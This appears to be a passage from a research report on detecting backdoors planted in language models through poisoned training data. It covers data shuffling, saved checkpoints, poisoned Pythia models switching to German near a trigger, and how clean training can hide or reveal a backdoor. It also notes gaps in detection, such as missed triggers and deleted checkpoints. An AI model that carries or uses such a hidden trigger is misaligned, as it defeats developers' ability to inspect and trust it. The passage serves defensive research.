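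Shuffling does little against poisoned content. The poisoned pretraining documents were already at random positions, and in the Llama experiment the poison was most effective when it was spread out. Developers who shuffle whole environments also give up any benefit of a planned curriculum. Shuffling only the tasks within each stage can keep some of that benefit, but someone could still manipulate the order of the stages.

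Saved checkpoints let a developer look for the behavior soon after the model learned it, when it may be easier to see. Just after poisoning, the Pythia models sometimes switched to German after phrases that only resembled the trigger. In the model that continued with clean training, these false alarms soon became rare, although much of the backdoor remained. An investigator who doesn't know the exact trigger would therefore have a better chance of finding the backdoor in the earlier checkpoint. Checkpoints also allow the branching experiments described earlier, but only if the developer saves the optimizer's state, which for Adam contains about twice as many numbers as the weights. Verification systems don't always keep checkpoints. *SciCheck* saves storage by deleting every segment that the verifier doesn't sample, which would leave large gaps for a later investigation.

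A checkpoint can also look clean because the behavior hasn't emerged yet, as in the poisoned-pretraining study by Hu and colleagues. The short trial of further training suggested earlier can reveal this if developers start it from the checkpoints before and after a suspected environment and use clean data. If a behavior occurs in 1% of attempts at both checkpoints, but the extra training leaves the earlier one at 1% and raises the later one to 40%, the environment had an effect that the first test missed.

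The test before the extra training is still necessary, because clean training can weaken a backdoor as well as reveal one. The length of the extra training also matters. Souly and colleagues compared three ways of mixing poison into the data, all of which produced nearly perfect backdoors. Under clean training, one of these backdoors at first weakened faster than another but was stronger after 3,000 steps. Testing at several points would reduce the risk of being misled by such a reversal, but all of these tests can still miss a backdoor if no prompt contains anything close to its trigger.
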